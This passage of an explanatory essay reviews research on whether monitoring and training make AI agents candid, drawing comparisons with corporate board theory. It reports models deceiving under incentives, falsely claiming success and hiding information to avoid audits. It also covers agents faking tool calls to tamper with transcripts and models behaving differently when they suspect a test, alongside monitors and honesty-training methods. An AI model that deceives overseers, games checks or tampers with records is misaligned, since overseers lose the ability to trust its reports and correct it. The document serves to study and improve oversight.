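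Xu and colleagues tested nine models on three kinds of task: using tools, writing code, and long projects in which the facts change along the way. The share of deceptive responses rose by an average of 41.64 percentage points when the tasks contained a temptation. It rose for every model on every kind of task, by between 8 and 97 points. On long projects, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the routine tasks and in almost all of those that contained a temptation, so a model's good behaviour on routine tasks is a poor guide to how it responds to temptation.

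#### Which temptation mattered most

On the tool tasks, incentives produced the highest rate of deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven. This is a little surprising because discussions of candor often concentrate on the fear of punishment. An overseer who stops threatening agents but still promises rewards for success may have removed the weaker motive. However, the researchers had no common scale for comparing the rewards and threats, so the rewards may have been stronger. The models were also responding only to descriptions of rewards and threats, perhaps in ways they had learned in training.

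Pressure and incentives both give an agent something to lose by being honest. If it admits it couldn't finish the contract review, it may be replaced, as threatened, or lose the promised work. Opportunity depends instead on what the overseer can see. An agent may find it easier to mislead an overseer who can't see its work, even if that overseer would respond well to an honest report.

None of the four conditions gives the overseer more power to take a decision away from the agent. DecepEval therefore doesn't test monitoring in Adams and Ferreira's sense, although readers could easily mistake its results for evidence about that kind of monitoring.

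The opportunity condition also doesn't isolate the effect of weaker checking. In one example, an agent must download inspection documents for an aircraft, but the download fails. The person receiving its report can't inspect the agent's files in either version of the task, but the tempting version adds: "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." The added text mentions the weak checking, but it also asks for the location of a file the agent doesn't have. An agent might invent a location because it was told to give one, without considering whether anyone would check.

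Comparing different kinds of work gives some indirect evidence on whether checking encourages candor. With temptations included, deception averaged 37% in coding, 51% in tool tasks and 87% in long projects. Xu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because anyone can run the tests. This fits the idea that agents are more candid when their work is easier to observe, but the tasks differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were also exceptions, deceiving much more often in coding than in tool tasks.

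#### When temptations came together

Researchers used 600 tool tasks to test whether adding temptations makes Claude Opus 5 more deceptive. They started with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Deception fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four, while refusals to do the task rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of the transcripts contained safety warnings, so the model may have become suspicious as the temptations accumulated.

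Refusals explain only part of the fall. Among tasks that the model didn't refuse, the share of deceptive responses fell from 77% to 45%, assuming no response counted as both a refusal and a deception. This suggests that a crude test with obvious temptations could make a model look more honest than it would be with a single ordinary incentive. But the result comes from one model and one order of temptations, so it doesn't show that agents in general behave better under heavier pressure.

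An AI model, Claude Fable 5, classified which responses were deceptive. Its verdicts matched those of human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. However, three of the nine models tested came from the same company as Claude Fable 5, and 100 cases are too few to rule out a slight bias in their favour.

### Telling a model that someone is watching

The simplest way to test whether the risk of getting caught makes a model more candid is to tell it that someone is watching.

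Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, inserted misleading hints into multiple-choice questions and recorded whether models mentioned them while reasoning towards an answer. For example, a model might be told that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B, when B is wrong. The study covered 11 models and 9,154 trials. Without special instructions, models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. When told that someone was monitoring and logging their reasoning, they mentioned it 21.8% of the time.

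That difference is small enough to be due to chance. With about 1,900 trials in each group, the true average effect probably lies between a fall of 1.5 points and a rise of 3.7. The notice therefore did little to encourage candor, but it also didn't make models noticeably more secretive, which would be expected if all scrutiny discouraged honesty.

Mehta also tried other wordings of the notice. Models mentioned the hint 33.2% of the time with the standard notice in this round, 37.3% when the notice promised higher ratings for openness, and 39.1% when it warned that hidden influences would be flagged. Both increases are what one would expect if rewarding honesty or penalising concealment helps, but each version had only about 220 trials, too few to show that such small differences are real.

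#### The cost of a direct order

A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Mehta told models to look for hints and report any they found, they mentioned the hint in all 1,969 trials. The rate was between 85% and 90% in a later round with more kinds of hint.

The same instruction led models to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. It also seemed to make their answers worse. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models chose the hinted answer 53.2% of the time, up from 29.5%. Perhaps looking for hints made models focus more on them. A board that demanded a list of every possible problem might similarly receive more warnings but find it harder to tell which ones mattered.

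Some of these figures are doubtful because Mehta counted reports with a program that searched for words such as "hint" and "notice". The program could have counted a model that wrote "I notice no hints here" as having reported one. The real rate of false alarms may therefore be lower than 68.2%, and some responses counted as genuine reports may not have reported a hint.

Mehta's conclusion that models deliberately leave hints out is too strong. It is based on 99.4% of them saying, when asked afterwards, that they had noticed the hint. If models told to look for hints often report ones that aren't there, they may also say yes when asked whether they saw one. Many of the omissions were harmless in any case. In more than a third of the main trials, the model ignored the hint, answered correctly and didn't mention it.

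#### Acting on a suspicion

Asking about a particular report is also different from giving a general warning. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a model's internal activity while it works to estimate the risk that it will falsely report success. Boards have no comparable tool for their chief executives. When the estimated risk was high, the system warned the agent and asked it to check its claims against its own record. False claims of success fell by an average of 40.6% in three small open models.

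A director might get a similar result by asking to see the evidence behind one doubtful forecast. The experiment doesn't show why the agents improved. They may have responded to the overseer's suspicion or only needed a reminder to look again.

#### Agents that tamper with the record

More monitoring could also lead agents to change what the overseer sees. Smyth and colleagues describe METR's findings on a 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

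These agents were already trying to cheat, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how an agent reviewing contracts would act. But a transcript is useful to an overseer only if the agent can't alter it, just as an audit is useful only if managers can't rewrite the accounts first.

### When an honest report attracts the checks

In the friendly-board theory, a chief executive withholds information because sharing it makes the board more likely to intervene. In the closest experiment with AI models, an honest report similarly makes a check more likely.

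In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had affected the answer. An overseer can check a part's rating by changing that part several times and seeing how often the answer changes. Checking every part would take a lot of computation, so the overseer has to choose which ones to check.

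Suppose changing one paragraph alters the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. If the overseer makes only three changes, the measured effect can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so even the honest rating will differ somewhat from the measurement. The penalty is the square of the difference between the rating and the measurement, and it averages 0.083 for an honest rating and 0.333 for a rating of 0.

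If the overseer chooses which parts to check without looking at the ratings, rating honestly is clearly better for the model. But an overseer may prefer to check the parts that the model rated as important. A model that rates everything at 0 then avoids all checks and penalties, while an honest model is penalized for being open. The overseer does the same amount of checking whether or not it uses the ratings, except when the model rates everything at 0.

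Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always chose the ratings with the best expected score. When the checks depended on its ratings, it falsely reported that 36.9% of the parts had no effect. All its ratings were truthful when the checks didn't depend on them, and about 98% were truthful when only a tenth of the checks were independent of the ratings.

They then tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the instructions listed the expected score for each possible report, models nearly always hid the important parts under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When the instructions described the rule but not the scores, the effect was much weaker. In repeated rounds with feedback, models moved in the expected direction.

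So these models could follow an incentive to hide information when someone stated it explicitly, but didn't reliably infer it. That may be why a short notice about monitoring had so little effect in Mehta's study. It also means results from today's models may not hold for more capable ones, or for models that have learned during training which reports lead to bad consequences.

An overseer can sometimes remove an agent's motive for silence without checking less. For example, a company could inspect a random sample of contracts after every review, whether or not the agent reported problems.

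Zhang and colleagues' experiment still differs from the board model in what the agent stands to lose. Their models lost points because the checks were imprecise, whereas Adams and Ferreira's chief executive loses control of the decision. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the share of reports checked from 5% to 100% but holds the reports fixed. It can therefore show how an agent's payments change with more checking, but not whether the agent becomes more or less honest.

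None of these experiments makes an overseer more willing to overrule an agent while treating honest and misleading reports equally. Nobody has therefore measured how much an AI agent would give up to keep control of a decision, which Adams and Ferreira call b. The evidence that agents hide failures is strong, but they could do so for reasons unrelated to wanting control.

### Models that suspect a test

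All these experiments rely on an agent behaving in a test much as it would at work. Smyth and colleagues consider this a major weakness of current safety tests, because a model may act differently once it infers that it is being tested. To make models less likely to suspect a test, they wrote neutral instructions and avoided anything that looked like an exam, such as multiple-choice questions.

Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. In one of Mehta's trials, run in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored a tag that marked the wrong answer as verified. When Mehta asked about the tag, the model said it was "possibly a test" of whether it would follow misleading information.

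Agents' suspicion that they are being tested could bias the results in either direction. Smyth and colleagues point out that if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rate of overclaiming is higher than the rate measured on OverclaimBench. In the DecepEval experiment by Xu and colleagues, suspicion could explain why Claude Opus 5 refused more tasks as the temptations accumulated. But an agent might treat an artificial task as a game in which a false report harms nobody, and so behave worse than it would with a real customer.

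Models that suspect they are being tested are a particular problem for research on monitoring. To measure how monitoring affects behavior, researchers need some agents to expect inspection and others to expect none. But a model that suspects a test has reason to think someone will read its transcript, whatever the instructions say. The two groups may then behave alike even if monitoring would change agents' behavior in real work.

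Records of real work avoid part of this problem. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports. This shows that agents also misreport their work outside laboratories, though the figure doesn't measure how many sessions contain a false report. A company that uses agents could learn more by randomly varying how closely it checks their work and comparing their reports with the transcripts. It would have to choose tasks in which an undetected false report could do little harm.

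## Whether training can make AI agents candid under scrutiny

A company that catches its agent hiding that it skipped some contracts can check the agent's work more closely or change its instructions. The developer of the underlying model can also train the model to report skipped contracts. A board, by contrast, can do little to change what its chief executive wants.

In training, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to respond more often in the ways that scored well. The model can keep these habits when it later works for customers and nobody is scoring it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, contrast this with how economists usually get people to reveal what they know. An auction designer takes the bidders' wishes as fixed and writes rules that make honest bidding in their interest.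 The auctioneer then has to hand over the object. A developer wants a model to answer honestly even when it will get no reward for doing so.

### A grader that rewards concealment

Suppose a developer trains the agent on contract reviews in which 40 of the 200 files won't open. The grader, which may be a person or another AI model, gives 10 points to a review that looks complete and 4 points to one that admits the gap, because a partial review is less useful. If the agent falsely claims that the review is complete, the grader catches this 30% of the time and gives no points.

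| What the agent reports | Score if the grader would miss the gap (70%) | Score if the grader would notice it (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could not read 40 files | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It read all 200 files | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Training would favour the lie even though this grader gives partial credit for honesty. To reverse this, the penalty for each lie it catches would have to exceed 10 points. Giving the honest report 8 points would also lead training to favour honesty, but a complete review would then earn only 2 points more, so the agent would have less reason to persist with a difficult file.

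None of these changes affects who makes the decision. Customers who later use the agent can reject as many reviews as they like without making it less candid, unless the developer also trains the model on their reactions. In the friendly-board theory, by contrast, the overseer gets more information by becoming less willing to intervene.

The developer could also score the report separately from the work. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI researchers did something similar with GPT-5. In a quarter of the training, GPT-5 performed a task and then reported any violations of OpenAI's safety policy, and the researchers trained it on the report instead of the task. In principle, admitting a violation then doesn't lower the score for the work.

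### When the grader's mistakes are predictable

A grader meant to reward honest answers can still reward dishonest ones if the agent knows more than the grader does. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen that are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest but wrong decision.

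Suppose the grader sees each contract but not its annexes. It assumes that a clause referring to an annex leaves the price fixed, which is usually right. The agent has read the annexes and knows that some let the supplier raise the price. If the clauses that refer to those annexes make up 5% of all clauses, an agent that reports what it believes will score 95%, while one that reports what it expects the grader to believe will score 100%.

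Friedl and colleagues call an agent of the latter kind an evaluation simulator. They prove that if, during training, the grader makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If the grader misjudged a random 5% of clauses, the agent couldn't tell which ones, so its honest answer would always have the best chance of earning a point.

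Even a grader that makes no mistakes in training may not be enough to produce an honest agent. If all the training contracts came without annexes, the grader would judge every clause correctly, and both kinds of agent would give the same answers and earn the same scores. They would behave differently only later, on contracts with annexes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training method doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Training that depends only on an agent's behaviour therefore can't guarantee an honest agent.

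The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The agent is "robustly capable", which means that it finds the highest-scoring way to respond however circumstances change.
- The agent and the developer divide the world into the same set of facts. Each question asks about one of these facts, and the agent answers with its single best guess.
- The agent is never wrong about what it observes directly.
- The grader makes the best possible guess from what it can see. Friedl and colleagues admit that this is too optimistic.
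- For the result about mistakes during training, the agent's answer must affect its score without changing the facts, and the best answer must depend on circumstances. Even then the result covers almost all such situations, not every one.

Perfect capability is the strongest of these assumptions. If an agent always finds the highest score and the grader rewards agreement with its own guesses, the agent will repeat those guesses. Real agents are not perfectly capable, and may never learn a subtle pattern in the grader's errors. The other theorem proves that flawless training can produce an evaluation simulator, but does not establish how often it will.

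The result is also more worrying for questions whose answers are harder to check. A grader can easily check in the transcript whether the agent opened an annex, but may be unable to tell whether the agent interpreted it honestly. The theorems do not rule out training that uses evidence from inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction.

This problem can arise even if the agent doesn't value control or fear bad news, so a more lenient grader that missed the same things would get the same answers, but a better-informed grader would help.

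### An observer inside the same model

Confession training teaches a model only to admit that it did something wrong. But a model can also misdescribe its own actions unintentionally. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests the broader approach of training a model to answer any question about its own behaviour. Developers can check many of these answers by running the model again and seeing what it does.

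#### How the observer works

A chat model normally has two roles, the user and the assistant. The researchers added a third, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and the assistant never sees the questions or the answers. The observer and the assistant use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's words.

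In one conversation, the assistant claimed to have run code that it hadn't, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly identified the claim as false.

The researchers prepared 49,900 examples for the first stage of training. In half, the observer saw a user's request and had to predict something about the assistant's reply, such as its opening words. The correct answers came from five replies the assistant had given. In the other half, the researchers had told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer saw the reply but not this instruction, and had to answer a question about how the assistant had behaved.

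Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the questions and answers. In about 15% of the examples with a hidden trait, the answer mistakenly quoted a different reply. These errors are probably closer to random noise than to a blind spot that the observer could learn to exploit.

A later stage rewarded the observer for reaching accurate predictions through reasoning. For example, it had to estimate how often the assistant would behave in a certain way if the user changed the request. The penalty was the square of the error, so an estimate of 50% lost 0.09 points if the target was 20%. In both stages, extra training kept the assistant's ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

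#### How well it detects misbehaviour

The researchers then gave the observer five tests unlike its training. It had to detect whether the assistant had changed a moral judgement to agree with the user, changed its answer to a science question because the user mentioned a harmful purpose, cheated on a coding task, or falsely claimed to be human or to have run code. It also had to predict whether irrelevant information, such as a bet, would push the assistant's numerical estimates up or down. The researchers could tell whether the assistant had changed its moral judgements because they had also asked it the same questions without giving the user's opinion.

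They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen conversation in which the assistant misbehaved as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The observer's average of 0.907 means it ranks such a pair correctly about 91 times in 100.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
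| The same training in the assistant role | 0.877 |
| An assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

Most of the improvement came from the training rather than the separate role. Training the assistant to answer for itself raised the score by 0.101, and moving that job to an observer added another 0.030. The two versions' training also differed in a few other details, so the role may not explain all of the 0.030. General honesty training also reached 0.884 when combined with an instruction to be honest.

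Sharing weights seems to matter a great deal. The two larger models were given the same examples about Qwen, but did worse than the untrained assistant did when asked directly. However, in a separate test of predicting the assistant's replies, the observer was right 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the model that interprets internal activity.

A detection method with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations contain misbehaviour, and a method flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would raise 11 false alarms for every real case it caught.

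#### Separate roles and separate boards

Adams and Ferreira's two-board system separates advisers from monitors by keeping their information separate. The assistant and the observer instead draw on the same internal computation but have separate rewards, so a developer can train the assistant to be helpful and the observer only to be accurate. A company couldn't do this, because its supervisory board can't share the chief executive's memory.

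But both systems depend on keeping the roles separate. The researchers recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

Unlike a supervisory board member and a chief executive, who are different people, the observer and the assistant are the same model, so whatever makes one unreliable may affect the other. The assistant also doesn't choose whether to confide in the observer, as a chief executive does with a board, and the observer can't overrule the assistant.

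The two roles affected each other. After the observer's training, the researchers collected new conversations and questioned the assistant directly. Its AUROC had risen from 0.776 to 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the same conversations. The observer's ability to report accurately may have carried over to the assistant. The assistant's misbehaviour may also have become more obvious, but the outside model that read the transcripts improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, so this is probably not the main reason.

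The observer gave less impressive results when it reasoned before answering, with an AUROC of 0.823, about the same as the outside model's 0.822. This may be because it had to state a single probability. The test of cheating had only 40 cases, and none of the tests involved a job as long as reviewing 200 contracts. The researchers tried the method on one model and didn't test models with hidden goals. They also don't know whether the observer can report the model's internal states or has just learned to predict its behaviour well.

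### Training a model to reason more openly

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer something more to read than the final report. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied whether training can also make it more informative. Monitorability is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

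In one training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, each time writing its reasoning and then an output. The method rewards reasoning that makes its own output easier to predict than the reasoning from the other attempts does. It doesn't need a monitor or examples of good and bad behaviour.

Suppose a short program has an 80% chance of following from its own reasoning, but only a 20%, 10% and 10% chance of following from the reasoning in three other attempts. The average of the four is 30%. The reward is the natural logarithm of 80/30, about 0.98, divided by the length of the output. If all four pieces of reasoning were so vague that the program had a 30% chance of following from each, the reward would be zero.

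The most informative quarter of attempts all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the vaguer ones. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, because the model could otherwise increase its reward by inventing a private code.

#### Restoring lost information

Anwar and colleagues began with models whose reasoning had become less informative. One wrote programs that mostly passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Another answered customers' questions and often denied that a product had a known defect. In both cases, a separate AI model monitored the reasoning for deception.

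| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat on the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Replies that deny a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Replies that disclose the defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

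The number of programs that cheated without the monitor detecting it fell from about 850 to about 170 per 1,000. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of replies to less than 2%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement in coding, because when Anwar and colleagues rewarded length alone until the reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

Part of the improvement came from better behavior rather than fuller disclosure. In coding, the model shifted mainly toward reasoning that already tended to produce correct programs. This is good for users but makes the coding results harder to interpret as a measure of candor. The customer-service results are closer to such a measure, because the model told far more customers about the defect.

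The penalty on private codes involved a tradeoff. Without it, the customer-service model disclosed the defect every time, but in coding, only 20.7% of programs worked, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programs that didn't cheat.

Anwar and colleagues also retrained a model that they had first trained to reason briefly. On difficult science questions, the first training had lowered the rating of its reasoning for completeness and clarity from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well in this case.

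#### Improving reasoning that was already intact

The method also helped a model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On three tests with harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the reply would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, even though the reasoning became shorter.

These experiments used short tasks. Anwar and colleagues expect the method to need more computation for agents that work in many steps, because it would have to generate and score many alternative ways of continuing the job. They also don't know how much of the gains would remain after further training or under deliberate attempts to evade monitoring.

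### Whether oversight will become harder

Training methods like these may have to make up for weaker oversight elsewhere. In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate and concludes that it is likely to do so unless developers act.

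The experts' main concern is that current methods depend on features of AI systems that may not last. Today's models often reason and store memories in text that people can read, but later models might do both in internal states that people can't read. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them.

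Taylor gives a more reassuring personal view, calling current oversight "Not great, not terrible". Taylor writes that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, sometimes because the systems admit it. Problems that a model isn't aware of are much harder to find, which also limits what any honesty training can achieve.

Most methods of training models to support oversight are at an early stage. Many of the experts in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* nevertheless thought that, with enough effort, such training could become central to oversight as models' written reasoning becomes less useful. They disagreed about whether the resulting honesty would carry over to real work. A model might behave honestly in training only because it recognises that it is being trained. This is a practical version of the problem Friedl and colleagues describe, in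 which an honest agent and a dishonest one look identical until training ends.

The report relies heavily on expert judgement, but UK AISI has since collected measurements. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) describes tests of advanced models before their release. The tests showed that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

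*Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training and use them only for checking. These sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training. For example, if a developer rewards an agent for opening all 200 contracts, the agent might learn to open every file without reading any carefully. A count of opened files would then look perfect. The developer could discover the problem by comparing the agent's list of clauses with a lawyer's, if it had never trained the agent on that comparison.
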